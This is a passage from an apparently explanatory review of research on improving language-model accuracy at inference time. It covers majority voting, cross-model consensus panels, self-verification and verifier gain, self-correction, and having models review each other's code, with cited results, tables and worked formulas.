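Coverage is the chance that at least one of several samples is right. If each sample is right with probability p, the coverage of n samples is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which keeps rising with n as long as p is above zero. On the 500 maths problems, coverage reached 88% while majority-vote accuracy stayed at 45%. So on 43% of the problems, the model produced the right answer at least once but the majority answer was wrong.

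Coverage can make a model look better than it is. Random guessing on a four-option question has a 97% chance of hitting the right answer at least once in twelve attempts. To turn coverage into accuracy, a system needs a selector, a way to pick one answer from the pool. A test suite can do this for programs and a proof checker for formal proofs. Without such a check, the system has to use a weaker selector, and majority voting takes the least extra work.

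*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) reports this limit in a contest with 50 olympiad-level maths problems. Voting over eight attempts by gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, solved an average of 39.3 problems across 21 runs. The organisers estimated that 20 attempts per problem by the same model would include a right answer for about 45.5 problems, and 100 attempts for about 49.

### Four selectors for the same twelve answers

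Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, compared selectors on a fixed pool, so that a better result could not come from better candidates. Qwen3-235B produced twelve candidate answers to each question, and four methods each chose one of them:

- Self-consistency took the most frequent answer.
- Self-scoring had Qwen3-235B rate each candidate from 0 to 10 and took the highest.
- Cross-model consensus had DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 each solve the question once, without seeing the candidates, and took the candidate that matched the most of their answers.
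- The best possible selection took a right answer whenever the pool contained one. It requires knowing the answers, so it serves only as an upper limit.

Liu's panel members solve each problem themselves, unlike panels of judges that grade other models' work. The benchmarks were two years of the AIME (an American school maths contest), three other sets of maths problems, graduate-level science questions (GPQA), and ten-option questions on many subjects (MMLU-Pro).

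| Benchmark | Questions | Self-consistency | Self-scoring | Cross-model consensus | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-2024 | 30 | 36.7% | 30.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| AIME-2025 | 30 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 95.2% | 93.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 65.4% | 62.2% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| GPQA | 198 | 33.3% | 26.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 43.8% | 43.9% | 46.2% | 48.9% |
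| GSM8K | 1,319 | 96.7% | 95.9% | 97.2% | 97.9% |

On AIME-2024, the consensus chose the right answer whenever the pool contained one, solving 17 of 30 problems, compared with 11 for self-consistency and nine for self-scoring. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 40–73% for the consensus and 20–53% for self-consistency. Their width matters less because both methods faced the same problems, and the consensus solved all 11 that self-consistency solved, plus six more. If the two methods were equally good, all six differences would favour the consensus about 1.6% of the time. On AIME-2025, the consensus gained two problems, but another table in the paper gives the same panel a score of 33.3%, which would mean no gain.

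OlympiadBench is better evidence because it has 674 problems. The consensus gained 7.2 points there, about half of what was possible. On MMLU-Pro it also gained about half of what was possible, but that was only 2.4 points. On GPQA it gained 2.6 of a possible 19.7 points, which Liu found was not statistically significant.

Having the model score its own answers never clearly beat taking the majority answer, and on GPQA it was seven points worse. Liu concludes that a model cannot judge its own candidate answers, but the experiment used only one scoring prompt. It also did not measure verifier gain, which is the share of verifier-accepted answers that are correct minus the solver's accuracy without the verifier.

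The scores are surprisingly low for such large models. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2025) reports that GPT-OSS-20B, a far smaller model, reaches 90.0% on AIME-2025 with unlimited voting. Qwen3-235B would have scored 43.3% even if a correct answer had been picked every time one appeared among its twelve. Something in Liu's set-up probably held the models back, perhaps the rigid step-by-step format the prompt demanded, so some of the errors the panel corrected may have come from the set-up rather than from gaps in Qwen's knowledge.

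### How another model can change the winner

The earlier example shows why answers from a different model can help. Suppose a second model also gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 45% of the time, but its common wrong answer differs from the first model's. With enough votes from either model alone, that model's common wrong answer wins. If each model supplies half the votes, the right answer wins with 40% of them, because each common wrong answer gets only 22.5%. If both models have the same common wrong answer, it still gets 45% of the combined votes and wins.

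Liu calls the rate at which a whole panel agrees on the same wrong answer the shared-error floor. No rule based on agreement can detect these errors, because the panel is unanimous. The formula has two parts:

Floor = sᴹ × ∏ ((1 − a)c + j) / (c + j), for j = 0 to M − 1, where c = 1/ρ − 1

M is the number of models, a is their average accuracy, and ρ is the average phi correlation between their errors. The product is the probability that all M models are wrong, assuming question difficulty follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. s is the share of wrong answers that match the most common wrong answer, so sᴹ is the probability that M wrong models all choose it.

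For example, if three models are each right 90% of the time, with ρ = 0.5 and s = 0.8, then c = 1, and all three are wrong with probability 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.7 = 3.85%. Multiplying by 0.8³ gives a floor of about 2.0%. If their errors were independent, the floor would be about 0.05%.

When several wrong answers are popular, the formula adds up a term like sᴹ for each of them. Liu used this version to predict the floor for a panel of all four models, including Qwen, answering the questions directly:

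| Benchmark | Panel right | All four agree | Right when all agree | Floor, measured | Floor, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97.3% | 93.5% | 98.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| MATH-500 | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% | 4.0% | 2.2% |
| AIME-2024 | 70.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0% | 1.1% |
| AIME-2025 | 43.3% | 20.0% | 100% | 0% | 1.6% |
| GPQA | 36.9% | 13.1% | 76.9% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
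| MMLU-Pro | 45.8% | 48.0% | 70.2% | 14.3% | 15.5% |

The predictions are close, but the formula needs a sample of questions with known answers to estimate a, ρ and s. A low floor can be misleading. On GPQA, the 3.0% floor is only six questions, but the panel was unanimous on 26, so nearly a quarter of its unanimous answers counted as wrong. On the AIME, the panel was unanimous on only 16 problems, too few to conclude much from a measured floor of zero.

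Liu describes the floor as near zero on mathematics and higher on science, where models share misconceptions. OlympiadBench doesn't fit this description, since its floor of 4.0% is higher than GPQA's. The figure for MMLU-Pro is high partly because its format gives models only nine wrong options to choose from.

Two of the six GPQA cases were grading mistakes, in which the panel's answer was right but in a different format. In a third, all four models gave an energy per mole, while the answer key had the same energy per gram. In another, all four linked a spectral line to hydrogen's well-known 21-centimetre line, while the answer in the key was the cold atomic gas between stars. In both of these cases, the models shared a habit of interpretation, much as the programmers shared misunderstandings of geometry.

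### Different errors or stronger models

The panel might have helped simply because its members were better than Qwen. When Liu had DeepSeek produce the twelve candidates, self-consistency alone scored 63.3% on AIME-2024, more than the consensus had scored with Qwen's candidates. So at least one panel member was much stronger on these problems. The panel's score also depended on which models were in it. Removing Claude or Kimi from the four-model panel lowered its AIME-2024 score from 70% to 50%, but removing Qwen or DeepSeek raised it to 77%.

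But strength cannot be the whole explanation. The consensus also raised the score on DeepSeek's own candidates from 63.3% to 83.3%. When Liu replaced the panel with stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8, the score with Qwen's candidates stayed at 35.9% on GPQA and rose by only 1.1 points on OlympiadBench.

In the most direct control, which kept average accuracy the same, Liu sampled each of the four models two, three or four times, averaged the four models' voting results, and compared these averages with the results of same-size panels of different models. On AIME-2024, the mixed panels scored 13.3, 16.7 and 12.5 points higher. On AIME-2025 and GPQA, their advantage ranged from −0.8 to +3.6 points.

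The correlations between errors partly explain why:

| Panel | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA | AIME-2024 | AIME-2025 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, resampled | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Three sizes of Qwen | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Different families | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.47 |

Switching from repeated samples of one model to models from different families reduced the correlation by 0.35 on AIME-2024, but only by 0.14 on GPQA and 0.11 on AIME-2025. The smaller gains on GPQA and AIME-2025 are consistent with decorrelation being the cause. However, the only large gain at matched accuracy comes from AIME-2024, which has just 30 problems.

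The case for using different model families is weaker than the case for using different models. On all five benchmarks, errors were less correlated in any mix of models than in repeated samples from one model. But on three of the five, errors were less correlated among the Qwen models than among models from different families. Models from different families had a lower average error correlation, but that result depends heavily on AIME-2024.

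Liu also acknowledges that a panel does not beat its strongest member when the members' abilities are very unequal. On a programming benchmark, the panel's consensus passed 90.9% of problems, while its best member alone passed 93.3%. The choice of model also mattered in the contest that Nitarach entered, where gpt-oss-120b solved about eight more problems than the smaller gpt-oss-20b with eight votes each.

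Nitarach tried to make gpt-oss-120b's votes more varied by having it use different strategies, such as starting with small cases or working backwards. The mixtures scored 38 to 40. Unmixed runs averaged 39.3 but ranged from 34 to 42, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. Nitarach argues that random sampling had already removed the correlation between errors, but the calculation behind this claim cannot show it. For N votes on a problem, the formula gives −1/(N − 1) whatever the mix of right and wrong answers.

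### A million steps with one model

Votes from one model can be extremely reliable when its errors are rare and scattered. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 mini to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves, and the system completed it without a single wrong move, which would have spoiled the solution.

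In each call, the model received the positions of the disks, the previous move and a fixed strategy, and had to give only the next move and the resulting positions. It did not receive the long history of earlier moves, which could have confused it.

At each step, the system kept sampling until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If a sample is right with probability p and all errors give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ), where d is the required lead. Meyerson and colleagues found error rates of around one in 1,000 for responses of normal length. If every step had exactly that rate, the results would be:

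| Required lead | Chance of error per step | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 votes | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 votes | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The calculation works only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step. In the earlier example, where the right answer has a 40% probability and a wrong one has 45%, the right answer would be the first to reach a three-vote lead only about 41% of the time, and requiring a longer lead would lower that figure. One such step among a million would probably have made the run fail.

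Meyerson and colleagues therefore looked for steps that went wrong repeatedly. In two test runs on the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong both times. But in the full run, when every response was kept, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than chance would explain. The system therefore discarded any response that was longer than 750 tokens (short pieces of text) or in the wrong format. About 10% of very long responses were wrong, often because the model's reasoning had become muddled and circular. Discarding suspect responses hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of steps on which both votes were wrong.

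Part of this filter was an external check. The program that read the responses also rejected any set of positions in which any of the 20 disks was missing or repeated.

One step still needed 18 votes. In published samples from that step, the model misread the order of the disks on a peg and proposed an illegal move. Two of these samples proposed the same move but wrote down different resulting positions, so the system counted them as different answers. Splitting the wrong votes helped the right answer, but this was partly luck, since both samples made the same underlying mistake.

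The puzzle suits this method unusually well. Its steps are small and alike, each has one right answer, and the prompt gave the model a strategy known to work. If that strategy had been wrong, the model would have followed it in every vote. In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues also had the model divide up the work itself, and with enough votes it solved every test multiplication of two five-digit numbers. But they leave open how many practical tasks can be divided into steps this reliable.

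### Repeated answers from one line of reasoning

Self-consistency requires each sample to start from scratch. Another method saves computation by repeatedly interrupting a model as it reasons to ask for its current answer, then stopping early if several successive answers agree. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) argue in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* that these answers are not separate evidence, because each one builds on the same text as the one before.

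One test of the method used 500 maths problems, with three reasoning traces (the text a model writes while working towards its final answer) for each. When three successive answers in a trace first agreed, the shared answer was right only 50.5% of the time. When the same traces ran to the end, 90.7% finished with the right answer. On one problem, the model gave 37 ten times in a row and later arrived at the correct answer, 46.

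Early in a trace, the agreed answer was often little more than a guess forced by the question. Mo and colleagues asked the question in two different wordings at the same point in each trace. The two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace, but only 16% of the time in the final third.

Requiring longer agreement did not solve the problem. With twelve matching answers required, the method saved 32% of the computation, but it stopped 216 times on an answer that the model would later have changed. In 155 of these cases the change would have corrected a wrong answer, and in 16 it would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. None of the 3,520 agreement-based stopping rules that Mo and colleagues tried met any of the three combinations of accuracy and savings they had set in advance.

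A rule that used the model's confidence at natural breaks in its reasoning met all three, although it also used only a single trace. So one trace can show when a model has finished reasoning, but repetition is a poor sign of it. Mo and colleagues did not directly vary how much the answers depended on one another, and tested only mathematics.

Asking a worker whether it is sure in the same conversation probably has a similar weakness, because its reply is conditioned on its first answer. A new session that sees only the question at least gives another sample from the model's answer distribution.

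## A model checking its own answers

A verifier, the simplest kind of critic, reads a question and a proposed answer, then accepts or rejects the answer. When one model is both solver and verifier, the second call has an answer to examine, which another plain sample would not, but it runs on the same weights that produced the answer. In Liu's experiment, Qwen3-235B scored its own candidate answers, and this was not clearly better than a majority vote.

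### Why checking can be easier than solving

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) describe three kinds of task on which checking an answer may be easier than producing one. The first is computational. Filling in a sudoku takes a search, but checking a full grid only means looking along each row, column and box. The second is factual. For example, a person who can't recall a name may still recognise it in a list. The third is aesthetic, such as writing great prose, which people can recognise even if they could never write it.

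A shared misconception can cancel this advantage. A programmer who makes the circumcircle mistake will also approve the faulty program, because it does what the programmer thinks it should.

A model needs some ability to do even an easy check. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much a model's accuracy rose when they kept only the answers it approved of. On small sudoku puzzles, Qwen2-72B's accuracy rose from 8.8% to 25.8%, but the versions with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained practically nothing.

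Two studies of self-checking on factual questions seem at first to conflict. Song and colleagues found that filtering changed accuracy on trivia questions by less than one point, although Qwen2-72B answered 41% of them correctly. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. It gave the right score 50% of the time, but it accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88%.

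The two studies used models of different generations, but the source of the wrong answers probably matters more. Davidson and colleagues made up the wrong scores, while Song and colleagues had each model judge answers it had just given, so even the wrong ones were answers the model was already likely to give.

Davidson and colleagues also taught smaller models invented facts and later replaced some of the answers. The models then gave the new answer when asked, but as verifiers they accepted both the old and new answers. Such a model could approve outdated work that it would no longer produce.

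### Verifier gain

Suppose a system samples answers from a solver until a verifier accepts one. The solver is right with probability a. The verifier accepts a right answer with probability t, its true positive rate, and a wrong answer with probability f, its false positive rate.

Each attempt ends in one of three ways. The verifier accepts a right answer with probability at, accepts a wrong one with probability (1 − a)f, or rejects the answer with the remaining probability r, in which case the system tries again. The chance that the system ends with a right answer is at × (1 + r + r² + …) = at / (1 − r), which gives:

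P(accepted answer is right) = at / (at + (1 − a)f)

This is the verifier's precision, the share of accepted answers that are right. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, define verifier gain as this precision minus the solver's accuracy:

Gain = at / (at + (1 − a)f) − a

Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time and a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the verifier accepts 54 right ones and 12 wrong ones. Its precision is 54/66, or 81.8%, a gain of 21.8 points over the solver alone. If the verifier shares many of the solver's blind spots and accepts 70% of wrong answers, it accepts 28 wrong ones and the gain drops to 5.9 points, and if it accepts 90% of them, the gain is zero.

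A verifier's accuracy can hide this. If the solver is right 90% of the time, a verifier that accepts every answer is 90% accurate but catches no errors.

The derivation treats all questions as equally hard. If the solver fails on the same 40% of questions every time, the precision is still 81.8%, but a rejection helps only if the system then declines to answer or passes the question to something other than that solver. Lu and colleagues checked their measure against actual resampling with 144 solver-verifier pairs. It predicted the improvement better with ten attempts than with three, as expected, since it describes the limit as the number of attempts grows.

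### Checking itself, a relative or an unrelated model

Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks of logic, mathematics, common sense and specialist knowledge. They compared three setups, in which a model checked its own answers, those of other models in its family, or those of models from other families. Each verifier wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

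Self-checking produced the smallest gains, and cross-family checking produced the largest. Better solvers did not gain more from checking their own answers. They were more accurate verifiers overall, but they accepted a larger share of the wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and a slightly smaller share of those from other families.

Self-checking fell further behind checking other families' work after models were trained to reason. The training raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5 models as solvers by 8.2% and that of Qwen3 models by 35.4%. It also made both families more useful as checkers of other families' work. But they gained less from self-checking because they accepted more of their own errors.

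Lu and colleagues measured how similar two models were by comparing embeddings of their solutions, which are lists of numbers that are close together when two texts are similar. When the solver and verifier were more similar, the verifier accepted more wrong answers and cross-family gains were smaller. This is a correlation, and accuracy may account for part of it. Two strong models write similar solutions partly because both are often right, and a solver that is right 95% of the time can gain at most five percentage points. Song and colleagues also found that a better solver's errors were harder for any given verifier to detect.

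Lu and colleagues count a base model and its further-trained version as two families. DeepSeek models of the size they tested are Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its larger R1 model. Some of the cross-family pairs therefore share an origin, and it is unclear from the averages whether those pairs did as well as the others.

Gains were also larger on logic puzzles and mathematics than on questions that test knowledge, where judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

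### Errors that survive the first check

Strong models may gain little from self-checking because they already check their work while answering. A reasoning model writes out a long line of thought before it answers and often rechecks earlier steps along the way. Lu and colleagues searched the solvers' outputs for phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong". These phrases appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the two older families that gained something from self-checking.

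This explanation is consistent with blind spots and can also account for the higher false positive rate. Suppose a model gets 20 questions in 100 wrong. Ten of the errors are slips, which it catches 90% of the time when it checks, and ten are misconceptions, which it catches 10% of the time. A first check finds half of the errors. If the model corrects those, one slip and nine misconceptions remain, and an identical second check will miss 82% of them. The miss rate rises from 50% to 82% because most of the remaining errors are misconceptions, even though the model checks just as strictly as before. A model from another family may still catch them, which would explain why cross-family checking continues to help.

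But counting phrases is a crude test, because a model can write "wait" and then repeat its mistake, or correct a mistake silently. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted errors in the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 models on school maths problems. In 55–78% of cases, the models left the planted error in the text but still gave the right final answer. They corrected it openly in less than 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B recovered openly in 42.7% of cases and silently in another 20.1%.

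A better test of leniency is to give several verifiers the same wrong answers. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this with six small models that answer questions about medical images. Each verifier worked in a fresh context and did not know which model had written an answer. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. Some verifiers are more lenient in general, and some models' errors are more convincing to every verifier. After adjustment for both, each of the six models still had odds of accepting its own errors that were 2.32 to 8.53 times its odds of accepting other models' errors. At these ratios, a verifier that accepts 60% of other models' errors would accept 78% to 93% of its own.

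When Jin and colleagues hid the proposed answer and had the model solve the problem again, it made the same or a compatible error 79.0% of the time. This suggests that the proposed answer had not simply swayed the verifier. Checking the answer was no easier than producing it, because both required the model to read the scan.

They got somewhat better results by changing the question. When a model's second answer differed from its first, they had it identify the smallest visible difference between the two, such as which side of the body a finding was on. A new session then looked only for that feature, without seeing either answer. As a result, the system withdrew 23.9% of its wrong acceptances and 12.1% of its right ones. The share of accepted answers that were right rose only slightly, from about 43% to 46%, as calculated from the published counts.

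### The dispute over self-correction

A critic that detects an error still has to get it corrected, and in 2023 and 2024 researchers disagreed about whether a model could do this alone. *Self-Refine* (2023) presented the optimistic case: one model writes a draft, comments on it and revises it, with three prompts and no further training. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) replied with *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They found that some of the reported successes had used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. The key protected every right answer from being changed. Without it, accuracy fell:

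| Model and task | First answer | Two rounds, no answer key | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

On the maths problems, GPT-3.5 more often changed a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse.

Other gains from self-correction came from a weak first prompt. In one of the writing tasks from *Self-Refine*, the feedback prompt described the task more fully than the prompt for the first draft. When Huang and colleagues ran this task, self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. A better first prompt scored 81.8 without correction, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1.

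*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argued the opposite, that models can correct themselves without outside feedback. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the debate in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and concluded that much of the disagreement came from comparing different things. They found no convincing case of a model correcting itself through prompting alone on general tasks. Self-correction did work on a few unusually suitable tasks, such as those whose answers split into parts that a model can check one at a time, and it worked with reliable outside feedback or after large-scale training for the purpose. They identified the model's feedback on its own answers as the weak point.

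The models in those experiments are now old, but *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) describes a pattern that fits the earlier example of slips and misconceptions. Two weaker models corrected their errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one. The paper's proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer shallow errors, so their remaining errors are harder to correct.

### The same error in two places

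A model may leave an error uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to correct it, or because it has the knowledge but doesn't use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these two causes by planting identical errors either in the model's own unfinished response, which the model then continued, or in the user's message. The errors ranged from simple ones, such as 1 + 1 = 3, to faulty steps in longer solutions to maths problems.

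Tsui defines the blind spot as the share of the model's success that disappears when the error is in its own text:

Blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own text) / (accuracy with the error in the user's text)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its correction rate when errors appear in its own text instead of a user's. A model that corrects 80% of errors in a user's text and 20% of the same errors in its own has a blind spot of 75%. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. These models evidently had the knowledge they needed, since they could correct many of the same errors in a user's message.

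Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. The word contains no information about the problem, so it can only have prompted the model to use information it already had. With its reasoning mode switched off, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of the errors in its own text. It recovered from 79.3% with "Wait" and from 89.4% with reasoning switched on.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training examples. In ordinary collections of example answers, the typical answer contains no word like "wait" or "however" that signals a change of course. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical answer contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Reasoning models had almost no blind spot. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples that contain corrections reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. More than 98% of the examples were unrelated to maths, so they are unlikely to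 have taught the model the maths it needed.

Every item in the benchmark contained an error, so doubt was always justified. The results therefore cannot show how often "Wait" would make a model in a pipeline abandon a right answer, which was the main problem Huang and colleagues found in their experiments.

The planted errors also differ from a model's own. When Tsui presented errors that models had made as a user's text, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. This is a lower bound on the knowledge the models failed to use, because a model may know more than it shows, whether the text is presented as its own or as a user's. Still, the result suggests that moving the work into a separate critic's prompt recovers only a small part of what the worker missed.

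### Models trained to check

Prompting a model to check its own answers adds no knowledge, but training it to do so can add some. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model to write and check mathematical proofs. Before this training, a model asked to prove a theorem and then assess its proof tended to call the proof correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

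Mathematicians first scored proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and a verifier was rewarded for giving similar scores. But the verifier could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right score for invented reasons. A second verifier, also trained on experts' scores, therefore judged whether the faults that the first one reported were real.

The proof-writing model then learned from both. Proof quality made up 76% of its reward, and an honest, accurate assessment of the proof made up the other 24%. A worthless proof scored 0 if the model called it perfect and 0.24 if the model fully described its flaws. In the last two rounds of training, repeated checks by the verifiers replaced all the human scores.

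In the final system, one model both wrote and checked the proofs. It wrote 64 proofs of each problem, checked each of them 64 times, and revised the best until one passed every check or 16 rounds had gone by. Human experts graded the results, and it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university contest. When it failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify what was wrong with its own proof. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a similar division of roles in Aletheia, which works on research-level mathematics using a generator, a verifier and a reviser, all based on Gemini Deep Think.

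Training can also improve the feedback a worker receives. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), an untrained verifier rejected a wrong answer to a counting problem, but its comments ended with "the final answer is actually correct". A worker that relied on those comments would have had no reason to change its answer. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that small models trained to check their own solutions also became better at judging other models' solutions and at correcting their own errors as they reasoned.

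A trained verifier can also become too strict. According to *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a verifier trained mostly on faulty proofs learns to reject good ones. To correct this, *AdvancedMathBench* had models repair faulty proofs using experts' suggestions, then added the repaired versions to the training data as examples of correct work. Models including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 judged which repairs had succeeded, so proofs with errors they missed could enter the training data as correct.

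*LeanPRM* (2026) avoids part of this problem by taking its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. The method translates ordinary written proofs into Lean's language and finds the first step that fails. It then trains a verifier on the original text and those labels. On four of five benchmarks, these verifiers did better than ones trained on human labels with the same training budget. The translation can still go wrong, but Lean's check of each step does not depend on a language model's judgment. Once trained, the verifier can check ordinary proofs without Lean.

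## Code written and reviewed by the same or different models

Many developers now use two coding agents in turn. One drafts a change to a program, and the other reads the task and the draft, looks for mistakes, and comments on the code or rewrites it. The review often happens before any tests run, so the second agent has to find faults by reading alone.

A reviewer that rewrites code can break a working program, whereas a verifier that only accepts or rejects answers can reject a correct answer but can't change it. Tests that neither the writer nor the reviewer has seen show how often review fixes a program and how often it breaks one.

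### Two agents in both roles

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems to two agents, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5. The problems were newer than either model's training data. Each agent wrote a program for every problem, then reviewed its own drafts and the other agent's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run anything. It had to return a complete final program, which could be the draft unchanged.

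In the table, a fix is a failing draft that passed the hidden tests after review, and a regression is a passing draft that failed them after review.

| Writer | Reviewer | Programs that pass | Fixes | Regressions | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | none | 83 (71.6%) | – | – | $0.19 |
| Codex | Codex | 98 (84.5%) | 21 | 6 | $0.31 |
| Codex | Claude | 104 (89.7%) | 26 | 5 | $0.44 |
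| Claude | none | 106 (91.4%) | – | – | $0.23 |
| Claude | Claude | 106 (91.4%) | 3 | 3 | $0.39 |
| Claude | Codex | 96 (82.8%) | 3 | 13 | $0.38 |

Codex's drafts improved whether Codex or Claude reviewed them. Claude's drafts did not improve when Claude reviewed them and got worse when Codex did. Both improvements and the decline are statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, though the decline only narrowly (p = 0.046).

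Having Claude and Codex review each other's code helped in one direction and did harm in the other. The difference between the models can't explain this alone, because that difference and the correlation between their errors are the same whichever model writes the code. The reviewer's ability must therefore matter as well.

Claude's ten failing drafts support the same conclusion. Claude and Codex each fixed three, so the outside reviewer was no better than the writer at correcting the writer's mistakes. The reviewers differed only in how many regressions they introduced, 13 for Codex and three for Claude. Ten drafts are too few to conclude that the two would always correct Claude's mistakes equally well.

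The advantage of a different reviewer is uncertain even for Codex's drafts. Six more programs passed after Claude's review than after Codex's self-review, but the published significance tests don't compare the two. The difference would be significant on its own (p = 0.03) only if every problem solved after self-review was also solved after Claude's review. A single exception would raise p to 0.07.

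The writer's accuracy affects the result too. Suppose a writer is right with probability a, and a reviewer fixes a share f of the failing drafts and breaks a share b of the working ones. Review raises the pass rate only if:

(1 − a)f > ab

Codex fixed 64% of its own failing drafts and broke 7% of its working ones. At those rates, it would have fixed about six of Claude's failing drafts and broken about eight working ones. Review of the same quality can therefore help a weak writer but harm a strong one, who has fewer failing drafts to fix and more working ones to break. Codex did worse than this on Claude's drafts, but Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of role order from the gap in ability. The two mixed orders, with 104 and 96 passing programs, do not differ significantly.

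Some regressions came from unnecessary rewriting. On one problem, Codex replaced Claude's working method for finding medians with one that failed. On another, while reviewing its own draft, it deleted a check that protected an edge case. Claude seemed to repair one part and leave the rest alone more often, but this impression comes from reading examples and was not measured. The prompt may have encouraged rewriting, since it told the model to write a final program but not to decide first whether the draft needed any change. Imbue (2026), an AI company that tested reviews followed by automatic fixes, recommends softer instructions that let the fixing agent skip hard issues and leave them to people.

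Not every fix involved a mistake in reasoning. In one case, Claude only removed formatting marks that had stopped the test program from reading Codex's solution. The paper doesn't report how many of the 26 fixes were of this kind.

Claude took an average of 86 seconds to write a draft, and Codex took 39. Xiang and colleagues think Claude probably checked its work more while writing, which would leave a reviewer less to find. Claude working alone was also cheaper than any arrangement with a reviewer, and none of those was more accurate.

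### Vulnerabilities that a model writes and then recognises

Codex fixed 21 of its own failing programs without new information, so in those cases it could do better than its first draft. *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) reports a similar gap between writing and reviewing in computer security.

Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote code for 50 tasks in which security matters. A mathematical solver called Z3 then searched for inputs that would trigger a fault. Finding such an input proves that the code is vulnerable, regardless of how a language model judges it.

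A typical flaw occurs when a program reserves memory for n four-byte integers without checking that 4n is small enough to represent. In 32-bit arithmetic, values start again from zero after about 4.3 billion, so if n is 1,073,741,825, the computer calculates 4n as 4. The program reserves four bytes and then writes more than a billion integers, overwriting the memory after those four bytes.

Blain and Noiseux gave 89 programs with proven vulnerabilities back to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models recognised 70 as vulnerable, or 79%:

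| Model | Own vulnerable programs recognised |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 17 of 17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 of 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 of 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13 of 19 |
| GPT-4o | 12 of 18 |

Telling the models to write secure code reduced the share of vulnerable programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%. As reviewers, the models used knowledge that they had not used as writers, even with that instruction. Similarly, the models in Tsui's study corrected errors in a user's text that they failed to correct in their own.

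But every program in the review was vulnerable, so we can't tell whether Mistral Large recognized the flaws or would have flagged safe code too. Each model was also asked for a security review, so it knew what kind of fault to look for, which a general critic in a pipeline would not. Blain and Noiseux founded the company that makes the detection tool. The models they tested are now old. They also didn't have other models review the same programs, so we don't know whether a different model would have caught the 19 vulnerable programs that the models missed when reviewing their own code.

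### Four kinds of independence

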